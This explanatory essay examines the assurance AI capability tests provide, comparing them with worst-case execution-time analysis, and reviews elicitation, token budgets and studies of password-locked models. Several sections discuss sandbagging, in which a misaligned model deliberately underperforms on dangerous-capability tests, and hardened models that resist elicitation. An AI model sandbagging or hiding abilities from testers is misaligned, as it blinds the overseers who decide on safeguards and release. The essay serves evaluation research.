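# How Much Assurance Different Methods of Testing AI Capability Bounds Provide

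## What a capability bound is and what can be uncertain about it

A capability bound is a statement that an AI system can do at least a certain amount (a lower bound) or at most a certain amount (an upper bound) under stated conditions. Developers deciding whether to release a system, and regulators checking them, most want upper bounds, such as a bound showing that a model cannot help an amateur break into the controls of a power grid. Tests provide lower bounds far more easily. Engineers of real-time systems, the computers in engines and aircraft that must respond by a deadline, face a similar problem. They need to know the longest time a program can take, but they can observe only how long it took in the runs they measured. They have developed four kinds of method for dealing with this problem, and the same four kinds can be used to classify evidence about what an AI system cannot do.

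### Capability and elicitation

A capability is something a system can do under the right conditions, whether or not it does so in everyday use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists reasons for measuring capabilities, including tracking progress, assuring safety and predicting whether future models could lead to catastrophic harm. The relevant measure depends on the reason. Average performance is useful for choosing a model for office work, but judging whether a model is dangerous requires knowing the best it can do, even if it rarely performs that well.

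Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity case in which elicitation greatly affected the result. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then tested the same model with new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through each step. GPT-4 Turbo now exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try repeatedly. Treating the original 5 percent as an upper bound would have understated the model's capability on this test by a factor of twenty.

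### Why one success proves more than many failures

Write p(s) for how well a model performs in set-up s, where a set-up fixes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and so on. The capability is the largest p(s) over all the set-ups that the stated conditions allow. Testers have tried some of these, and the most extreme value they have seen so far is the high-water mark. The largest value in part of a collection cannot exceed the largest value in the whole, so:

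high-water mark = max p(s) over tested set-ups ≤ max p(s) over all allowed set-ups = capability

One success establishes a lower bound on a model's capability. A failure counts against only one of the set-ups that might have worked, and for a language model the number of possible set-ups is practically endless. Even in the same set-up, a model may fail today and succeed tomorrow, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts will all fail about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). A test record with no successes on the dangerous task is therefore compatible with an ability that appears only in an untested set-up, or one that appears only occasionally in the set-ups tested.

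A success is evidence of capability only if the scoring is right and the model solved the task rather than recalling the answer from its training data. Even then, the bound applies only to tasks like those tested. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model answering 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from a standard set.

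The term "upper bound" can also mislead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes finding the "upper bound" of what agents (models that act through tools over many steps) can achieve as a pressing aim of testing. It recommends small samples, partly because a human can then step in when an agent runs into a CAPTCHA or a broken server. This is a sensible way to get better performance from an agent, but the best result observed is still a lower bound on what the agent could do.

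Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, and that more thorough testing of the current kind will not help, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. This seems right for a bound that must hold across every possible set-up. However, their discussion of misuse leaves room for a conditional upper bound. If testers are better than any attacker at eliciting dangerous behaviour, for example because they can fine-tune the model and attackers cannot, then attackers will not elicit anything the testers could not. A leak of the model's weights would invalidate this bound by letting attackers elicit behaviour nearly as well as the testers. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations did not meet the condition. The bound also does not cover a model that pursues its own aims, since such a model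 might use abilities its testers never found.

### Thresholds and the inability argument

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has decided in advance that something must change, such as the safeguards or the decision to release. Showing that a system stays below the threshold means defending an upper bound on its ability. Under their frameworks, some developers try to make this easier by testing for milder precursor abilities and relying on a gap, called a "safety buffer", between those and the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor abilities may appear at the same time as the dangerous ones.

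An inability argument rests on such a bound. It holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. It can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the simplest and best understood argument of its kind, and observes that developers at the time largely relied on it, whether or not they stated it explicitly.

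Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks starts with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks this claim into risk models, such as a technical non-expert using the system to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find). The developer then shows that a non-expert using the system does not reach the apprentice's level on those tasks. Each step in this argument needs a supporting claim: that the list of risk models is complete, that the puzzles represent real attacks well, and that the testing followed good practice. The argument also depends heavily on what can be called the transport assumption, that success rates in real use will be no higher than those measured in tests. Goemans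 and colleagues keep their top-level risk threshold qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI.

### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take to run on given hardware. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) defines it over every valid input and every initial state of the hardware, and adds that at least one run must reach it. Engineers could measure it directly if they knew which input and state produced that run, but in general they do not know, and there are too many combinations to try.

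Nélis, Meumeu Yomsi and Pinho, in *Timing Analysis Methodology*, sort timing analysis methods into four categories. The most common in industry is to run the program many times and record the longest time, which Bate, Griffin and Lesage (2020) call the high-water mark in *Establishing Confidence and Understanding Uncertainty in Real-Time Systems*. Engineers often add a margin, such as 20 percent, but they choose it by judgement, and it doesn't guarantee that no run will take longer. Probabilistic estimation fits a statistical model to the measured times to estimate how likely a run is to take longer than a given time. In hybrid analysis, engineers measure short stretches of the program separately and combine the measurements using a model of the program's structure. Static analysis derives a bound from the code and a model of the hardware, without running the program.

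An invented example puts the four side by side. Suppose that a loop in some controller can take at most 85 microseconds, a fact its engineers do not know, and that they have obtained these figures:

| Figure | Microseconds | As an upper bound on the longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Longest observed run | 62 | Unsafe, 23 too low |
| Fitted estimate, exceeded once in a million runs | 78 | Unsafe, 7 too low |
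| Hybrid bound | 80 | Unsafe, 5 too low |
| True worst case | 85 | Exact |
| Static bound | 110 | Safe but pessimistic, 25 too high |

Adding the customary 20 percent to the observed 62 microseconds gives 74.4, which is still unsafe. The claim that one run in a million takes longer than 78 microseconds may be true, and the figure becomes unsafe only when someone takes it for the longest possible run. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean warn against a related mistake, which is to read such a figure as a degree of confidence that the worst case lies below it. They read it as a frequency over many runs. If the controller executes the loop a hundred times a second, a million runs take under three hours, so an overrun would happen several times a day, and whether that matters depends on what the controller is used for.

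Hybrid analysis has a better reputation than the invented figure of 80 suggests. Nélis and colleagues write that hybrid methods generally give safe estimates, but that nobody can be sure the measurements included the worst case. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean write that today's hybrid methods cannot guarantee an upper bound. These statements are compatible, because the estimates can usually be high enough even if nobody can guarantee that a particular one is.

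Only the 110 comes with a guarantee. A sound bound is one that no run can exceed if its stated assumptions are true, and *Real Time Spent on Real Time*, an insider's history of static timing analysis, insists that this is a yes-or-no property. An unsound method is not "more conservative" than another just because its estimate happens to be higher. The guarantee also depends on the assumptions being true. When the analysis cannot work out how often a loop repeats, the engineer has to supply the limit by hand, and the bound is then guaranteed only if that limit is correct.

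A pessimistic bound can also cause problems. If the loop must finish within 100 microseconds, it always will, but the static bound of 110 cannot show this. *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis* (2015) points out that an engineer whose bound exceeds the deadline cannot tell whether the bound is loose or the program really can overrun. If the deadline is 82 microseconds, the loop can miss it, but all three of the lower figures would indicate that it meets it. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, therefore judges a timing tool by whether its bounds are safe and whether they are tight.

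### Chance and ignorance

A test record can leave the truth uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs and remains even if we know all the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates both with a coin. The number of heads in a hundred tosses of a fair coin varies by chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the coin comes from someone else's pocket, we also don't know whether it is fair, which is epistemic uncertainty.

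Suppose the borrowed coin lands heads 30 percent of the time. After ten tosses with three heads, the estimate of its bias is 0.30, with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of the mistake) of about 0.14. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / number of tosses), so after 1,000 tosses with 300 heads it falls to about 0.014. By then most of the uncertainty about the bias is gone, but the next toss is as uncertain as before, because the chance of heads is still 30 percent however many times the coin has been tossed.

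More testing can remove epistemic uncertainty about an unknown value inside a model, such as the coin's bias, and leave only the aleatoric. But when the model omits something important, more of the same test may not provide the information needed to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, separate these two kinds of ignorance and consider omission possibly the hardest form to quantify. For example, the person tossing the coin may be able to learn to make it land heads, which a thousand ordinary tosses would not reveal. For AI, the omission is often a matter of elicitation. A thousand more trials with the old scaffolding would have made GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent a very precise estimate but left the 71 percent undiscovered.

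Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends partly on how the system is described. Chowdhary and Dupuis treat aleatoric variables as truly random, whereas Davis and Cucu-Grosjean remark that a coin toss has no random element and that someone who knew the throw precisely enough could predict it. Many programs likewise take exactly the same time whenever the input and the hardware state are the same. For such a program, "once in a million runs" describes how often a bad combination of input and hardware state occurs, and the figure applies in use only if the tested combinations represent those that occur there. Bate and colleagues accordingly count measurement as a source of new epistemic failures, including imperfect timings and approximations in the analysis.

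AI evaluations often leave out even the easier half. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed tests of hiring tools and found that results came without any estimate of variability 75 percent of the time. Those tests measured fairness, not dangerous capability, so the figure only shows a habit in one neighbouring literature.

### Arguing the doubts separately

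Bloomfield and Rushby build the distinction into the structure of a safety argument. Their example is the statistical testing used in some nuclear applications. Testers give a system random demands that match the pattern of expected use, then use the results to claim, with a given level of confidence, that its probability of failure on demand is at most some figure.

A first draft of the argument goes straight from the test report to that claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby split this inference into separate steps. The report establishes only that the system passed N tests. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored, so the argument needs evidence of N successive demands without failure, and no other failures observed. A statistical model then connects this evidence to the reliability figure. The confidence attached to the figure depends on the extent of the testing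 and reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. The claim that the model is valid and correctly applied is separate and needs its own evidence.

A second branch of the argument deals with doubts about the testing. In it, the developer has to show that the oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome was correct) and the test procedure were sound, and that the software tested was the actual software. Raising N from a thousand to a million strengthens only the first branch. An AI developer whose tests found no sign of the capability would also have to show, in the second branch, that the tests would have drawn it out if the model had it.

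Bloomfield and Rushby also have a way of asking how much that clean sheet is worth. Evidence should discriminate between a claim and its negation, so they compare the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false. One measure they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

which is near zero for weak evidence. Let c be "the model lacks the capability" and e the clean sheet, and suppose that an incapable model always produces one. If the tests would miss a capable model nine times in ten, the measure is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If they would miss it one time in twenty, it is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. The numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against attaching numbers at all, since in their view asking the question informally does much of the good. They ask it of an oracle that engineers had validated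 on the previous version of a system, and conclude that, without further evidence, the validation is worth nothing for requirements that have since changed. An elicitation method that proved itself on last year's model invites the same question.

### Where the comparison with AI is strained

The fourfold division is borrowed from timing analysis, and no published work seems to have applied it to AI capability. The closest work is *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024), which applies the statistics of rare extremes used in timing analysis to how long machine-learning algorithms need to converge, so it still concerns running time rather than capability.

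Running time on a fixed machine is a single number, so any two runs can be ranked and the meaning of "the longest" is clear. Capability depends on the task, the tools, the computation budget and the user's skill. If one model is better at finding software flaws and another at exploiting them, there may be no way to rank them overall. A tester can get a definite quantity by fixing all of these conditions, for instance by measuring the success rate a novice achieves with the model on a given set of puzzles, with given tools and a given number of attempts. The bound then applies to that setup, and extending it to any other relies on the transport assumption.

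Another difference is that a static timing analysis has to cover a fixed set of states, which is finite but too large to explore one by one. For an AI model, the list of set-ups grows after the test whenever someone devises better scaffolding or a new way to train the model further. An upper bound on capability may therefore need an expiry date, while a bound on the loop does not need one unless the code or hardware changes.

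Finally, a model, unlike a timed loop, might recognise that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a misaligned model might then deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, which they call sandbagging. They think further training may bring out the hidden ability if testers have examples to train on, but not if no human has yet thought of that ability.

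## High-water-mark testing: the best result found so far

Engineers who bound a program's running time by measurement take the longest run they have seen, called the high-water mark, and add a safety margin. Rapita Systems, which sells timing tools, gives the customary 20 percent as an example of a margin. To show why timing matters, it uses the example of a car's airbag, which may protect the driver less well if it opens late. Safety guidance for aircraft and car software calls for worst-case estimates of this kind.

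### The safety margin

A 20 percent margin is enough only if the true worst case is at most 1.2 times the longest observed time. It would have been too small for the loop in the earlier example, whose longest observed run took 62 microseconds and whose true worst case was 85. The engineers would have needed a margin of 37 percent, but they could not have calculated that without already knowing the true worst case. Rapita gives no derivation of the 20 percent figure.

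Past experience is probably the best justification for a margin. Suppose a manufacturer runs static analysis on thirty older controllers, and none of the resulting bounds is more than 12 percent above the highest value measured in testing. A 20 percent margin on the next controller then looks reasonable, provided that it resembles the other thirty and that the engineers tested it as thoroughly. If the new controller has a different processor, the same margin has weaker support.

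### What the record supports by itself

Some things follow from a record without any margin. Suppose that testers have n results from runs that are independent and alike, meaning that each run draws its result from the same distribution, and that no two results are equal. Now add one more run. Each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the largest, so

P(the next run beats the record) = 1/(n + 1)

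The same reasoning covers m further runs. The largest of all n + m results is equally likely to be any of them, and m of them are still to come, so

P(at least one of m further runs beats the record) = m/(n + m)

With 100 tests and 10,000 later uses, the chance that at least one use beats the test record is 10,000/10,100, or about 99 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, the testers would need 19 tests for every later use, or 190,000 tests for 10,000 uses. A widely used system will therefore almost certainly beat its test record, unless the record is at the limit of what is possible.

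The formula holds for a distribution of any shape, so it cannot show how far a new record will exceed the old one. If running times are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the longest of 100 runs will on average be about 99 percent of that maximum, and a 20 percent margin is more than enough. If instead the chance of exceeding a time x falls off as 1/x², the longest of 10,000 runs will typically be about ten times the longest of 100, and a 20 percent margin is almost useless. The chance of a new record is 99 percent in both cases. Choosing between the two shapes requires a statistical model of the extremes, which probabilistic estimation adds.

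Both conditions cause problems in AI testing. Results on a pass-or-fail task are nearly all ties, so 1/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the chance that the next run sets a record. If no run succeeds, a separate confidence limit applies, which belongs with the statistical methods. The condition that runs be alike is harder to meet. Users bring prompts and tools that the testers never tried, which can make a new record more likely than the formula suggests, but testers can also work harder than most users will, which makes a new record less likely.

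### The same procedure for an AI model

For an AI model, the record is the best score testers obtain over all the prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and kinds of further training they try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. They included prompt engineering, the choice of settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task), breaking the developer's safeguards, and scaffolding. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. Time was one constraint. Its lightest tier of automated tests took a few days, and AISI had low confidence that these showed a model at its best. The most thorough tier, in which experts probed the model by hand,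 could take several weeks.

Taking the maximum also introduces an error that timing engineers mostly avoid. They measure how long a run took, to within the precision of the clock, whereas a score on fifty tasks only estimates a success rate. Suppose testers try twenty prompts, each on its own set of fifty tasks, and the model's true success rate is 30 percent with every prompt. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the best of the twenty will typically be about 42 percent, and the testers may mistake luck for a better prompt. If they scored that prompt again on fresh tasks, the result would fall back to about 30 percent. AISI guards against a related mistake by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring. The inflation errs on the safe side for someone who wants an upper bound, but it means the highest score is no longer a valid lower bound.

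In AI testing, the counterpart of the engineers' safety margin is an allowance for elicitation methods that nobody has tried yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on the practices of its member AI developers, recommends "buffer room for technique improvement", or treating results as valid only for a limited time. It doesn't specify how large the buffer should be. The engineers' 20 percent would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo on the memory-error test described earlier. That margin would have raised the first score from 5 percent to 6 percent, but new scaffolding raised it to 71 percent.

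### Larger computation budgets

Improving scaffolding takes ingenuity, but testers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer. Most tests cap the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. The cap used to matter little, because agents lost track of what they were doing and extra tokens mostly added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, found that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

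AISI ran a subset of its private hacking tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so testers have no obvious place to stop. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

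*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the question beyond hacking. It tested three generations of Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same general-purpose scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the history grew too long and let a model submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. The table gives the average gain over the budget that published tests usually allow.

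| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

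The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report a spread around each that is nearly as large as the gain, and their FrontierMath sample had only twelve tasks. The small gains for software partly reflect where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of work, reports that performance on the same two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Published software engineering tests already allow budgets near or above the top of that range, so most of the gain comes before the table's starting point.

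McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether performance was still rising when the token budget ran out. They counted a curve as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap. In AISI's hacking data, which they also included, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles. The token budget therefore limited the best scores on these tests, which is why AISI treats such scores as lower bounds.

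AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model still succeeds 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Adding a 20 percent margin to the 40-minute estimate would have given only 48 minutes. For frontier models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate has to be an extrapolation and should be read with some caution.

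The tests can also limit the record. In the same month AISI reported that two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. A near-perfect score shows the minimum a model can do but gives little idea of how much more it could do. At that point, harder tests are more useful than bigger token budgets. One of AISI's harder tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

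More computation does not improve results on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems. With more computation, agents solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, but did not do meaningfully better on the defensive benchmark, where the runs that used the most computation did not necessarily do best.

A model whose score curve has flattened may still be capable of more. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed the results as passes and fails, allowing further submissions after the first added 14 points. Splitting the full token budget over ten separate attempts, rather than one long one, raised the success rate from 50 to 78 percent, counting a success in any of the ten. Part of the contrast may come from the change in scoring, but it shows that a model can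 stop improving when tested one way and still improve when tested another. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Some of these gains are also available only to certain users. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only its first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone trying to break into a computer can try each exploit and discard the ones that fail, so crediting any correct submission is realistic for that user. A patient asking for medical advice usually can't test the answers this way.

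### Models with a known hidden ability

Tests with larger budgets show that earlier tests missed something, but not how much the best available test still misses. To measure that, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. They can train a model to show an ability only under a set condition, then measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers when the condition is absent.

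In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password on writing code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

Fine-tuning on good worked examples was very effective. When a task called for a long answer, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject in a benchmark usually recovered performance on the others too. The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where fine-tuning left a large gap between the recovered and full performance.

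The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own true level, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that this finding weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

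They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score the model's own answers but no worked examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model started out imitating a very weak model, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. Testers looking for an ability that no human has could face the same problem, since they could have few successes to reward and would also lack good examples to train on.

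*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and on a hardened version trained further to resist elicitation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden ability, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

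Le and colleagues then tried a different kind of steering, which sets one component of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model performs honestly. They tested it on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and measured the share of the hidden ability recovered:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

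On multiple-choice science questions, the new method recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden ability, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent. (Above 100 percent, the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Adding random noise to the model's weights, which earlier researchers had proposed for exposing hidden abilities, recovered at most 3 percent. On three models specialised for code, the new method recovered 92 to 105 percent of a hidden coding ability, but on a general-purpose model it recovered only 39 percent and made the model's other output worse.

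These figures overstate how well the new method would work on a real model, because it needs a few recordings of the model performing honestly. The researchers could get these by supplying the password, which testers of a real model would not have. A version that did not use the password recovered only about 28 percent.

The methods recovered much less of the ability from the hardened models. On the version that Le and colleagues built, fine-tuning and every other method they tried recovered at most 19 percent, even though the ability was almost intact when they supplied the password. On Hofstätter and colleagues' hardened model, the new steering method at first seemed to recover 89 percent, as measured by which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method recovered 35 percent of the ability in usable form.

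A further successor suggests that no single method is reliable across models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared elicitation methods on four versions of Mistral, two with a password lock and two with a hardened one. The table gives percent accuracy after elicitation, not the share recovered.

| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-tuned | Hardened, base model | Hardened, instruction-tuned |
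|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Adding noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small added component | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own change to the weights | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

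Three different methods produce the best results in the four columns. Fine-tuning, which had worked well for Greenblatt and for Le, did worse than putting five examples in the prompt on the password-locked models, but more than twice as well on the hardened base model. The papers used different models and training set-ups, which may explain the disagreement. Testers of a new model cannot know in advance which result theirs will resemble, so they have good reason to try several methods and keep the best score.

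In principle, these experiments could provide a measured allowance for what the tests miss, which the engineers' margin lacks. Suppose a model scores 25 percent with an ordinary prompt and 30 percent after elicitation. If the elicitation method recovers everything, the true figure is 30. If it recovers only 19 percent of what is hidden, as the best method did on Le and colleagues' hardened model, the true figure is 25 + 5/0.19, or about 51. If the method might recover nothing, the score of 30 sets no upper limit. The allowance therefore depends on which of the artificial models the real one resembles, and nobody has a good way to find that out.

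The easier cases may be too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden ability may be less prominent inside the model than one that researchers trained in and then locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training. That study tested ten models with a single team of auditors and offers no statistical guarantees.

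### Can a record ever support an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart would say that more thorough testing cannot fix these difficulties, since testers have no principled way to tell how close they have come to a model's best performance. In their view, testing the parts of a dangerous task separately does not solve the problem either, because models can learn from material in the prompt. A model that is partly competent at several of the necessary skills, or even one that narrowly fails every part, might learn enough while working to complete the task. They think this limitation applies to any approach that infers capabilities from observed behaviour.

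The 2026 results mostly support them. Raising the token budget is about the simplest form of elicitation, and it multiplied the length of the tasks that models could complete by six or seven. The experiments with locked models partly answer one point, because they let testers check an elicitation method against a known truth. But the check covers only abilities that researchers have planted, and the methods often failed it on the hardened models.

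The reply builds on the conditional bound that Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow for misuse. Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know the best that the people who will have access to it could get out of it. Write T for the set-ups that the testers tried and U for the set-ups available to a given kind of user. A bound for that user requires only that

max p(s) over U ≤ max p(s) over T

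The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises testers to match their effort to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. It also advises testing a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, since even attackers with few resources can often get round them. AISI also says it adjusts its elicitation to the risk, doing more specialised work where it is worried about well-resourced attackers.

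A developer might report such a result as follows (the details are invented): "On 71 hacking puzzles, with fine-tuning, no safety restrictions, 50 million tokens and five attempts per puzzle, the model solved none of the expert-level ones. We expect this to hold for six months for users who can reach the model only through our service." The developer could reasonably use this result in deciding to offer the model as an online service. It would not support publishing the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model and keep improving the scaffolding for years.

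Whether testers meet the condition depends on what users can afford. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An amateur can afford that, so a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens doesn't bound what an amateur could do. AISI also expects larger budgets to become more accessible as the price per token falls.

Other weaknesses of the reply are harder to quantify. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that abilities that can't be elicited at launch may become accessible months later as prompting and tools improve, and that attackers may combine models with complementary strengths, while testers usually examine one model at a time. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a hostile state, whose skills are classified and therefore hard to estimate.

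The reply seems right about amateurs without access to the weights, if the testers have used a generous budget and the result has an expiry date. But nobody can currently show that testers did at least as well as a state could, or as anyone could once the weights are public. The disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart is therefore mostly about whether testers meet this condition, not whether such a bound is possible.

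### Chance and missing knowledge in a record

The best result found so far accounts for chance only through the number of attempts made. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, five attempts will all fail 59 percent of the time, making the task look out of reach. To rule out luck, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its five attempts succeed, a standard the 10 percent task would meet only about 8 percent of the time. That standard is sensible for comparing generations of models but wrong for an upper bound on danger, since an attacker may need only one success and would get at least one in thirty attempts 96 percent of the time. High-water-mark testing counts a single lucky success but does not record how often the model succeeds, so a reader cannot tell an ability that appears in half of all attempts from one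 that appears once in a thousand.

Missing knowledge enters only through the margin. Engineers and AI testers alike use that one number to cover both bad luck in the runs they made and everything they did not think of trying, and nothing in the record shows how much of it each requires. Repeating the same test helps only with the luck. (Whether a longer series of failures should make anyone more confident is a question for later.)

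A better sign of what testers are missing is how much the score changes when they switch methods. On the password-locked, instruction-tuned Mistral model, accuracy ranged from 16 to 52 percent depending on the method, so a team that had tried only one or two could have been badly wrong. But agreement between methods doesn't prove that they have reached the model's limit. On Le and colleagues' hardened model, fine-tuning, their own steering method and several more elaborate interventions all recovered little, yet with the password the model still performed almost as well as it had before the researchers locked it.

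## Probabilistic estimation from repeated trials and extreme values

A long run of failures limits how often a model could be succeeding, whereas its best result alone does not show how often it succeeds. For example, a model that solved a task on half its attempts would almost never fail three hundred times in a row. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on the success rate from the number of failures. When tests measure something finer than pass or fail, statisticians can also estimate how far future results will exceed the best result so far. Both calculations depend on assumptions about how the test attempts relate to each other and to later use.

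### An upper limit from failures alone

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task with the same unknown probability p on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a clean sheet less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

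(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is approximately 3/n, because 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n) and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x for small x. After 30 failures the exact limit is 9.5 percent per attempt, and after 300 it is about 1 percent. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many failures.

The 95 percent figure describes the procedure. Whatever the true p is, testers will see no occurrences in their trials and set a limit below p at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that this particular model is under the limit also depends on what the testers believed beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. Bayesian updating, covered later, takes those beliefs into account. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* makes a similar distinction for dangerous failures in engineered systems. The aleatory probability of failure is generally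 unknown, so an assessor works with an epistemic probability, which reflects what the assessor can know from the evidence.

A limit of 1 percent per attempt sounds reassuring, but a model at that limit would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1 percent, (1 − p)^1,000 must be at least 0.99, so p can be at most about 0.00001. The number of failures needed to show this is

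n = 1,000 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298,000

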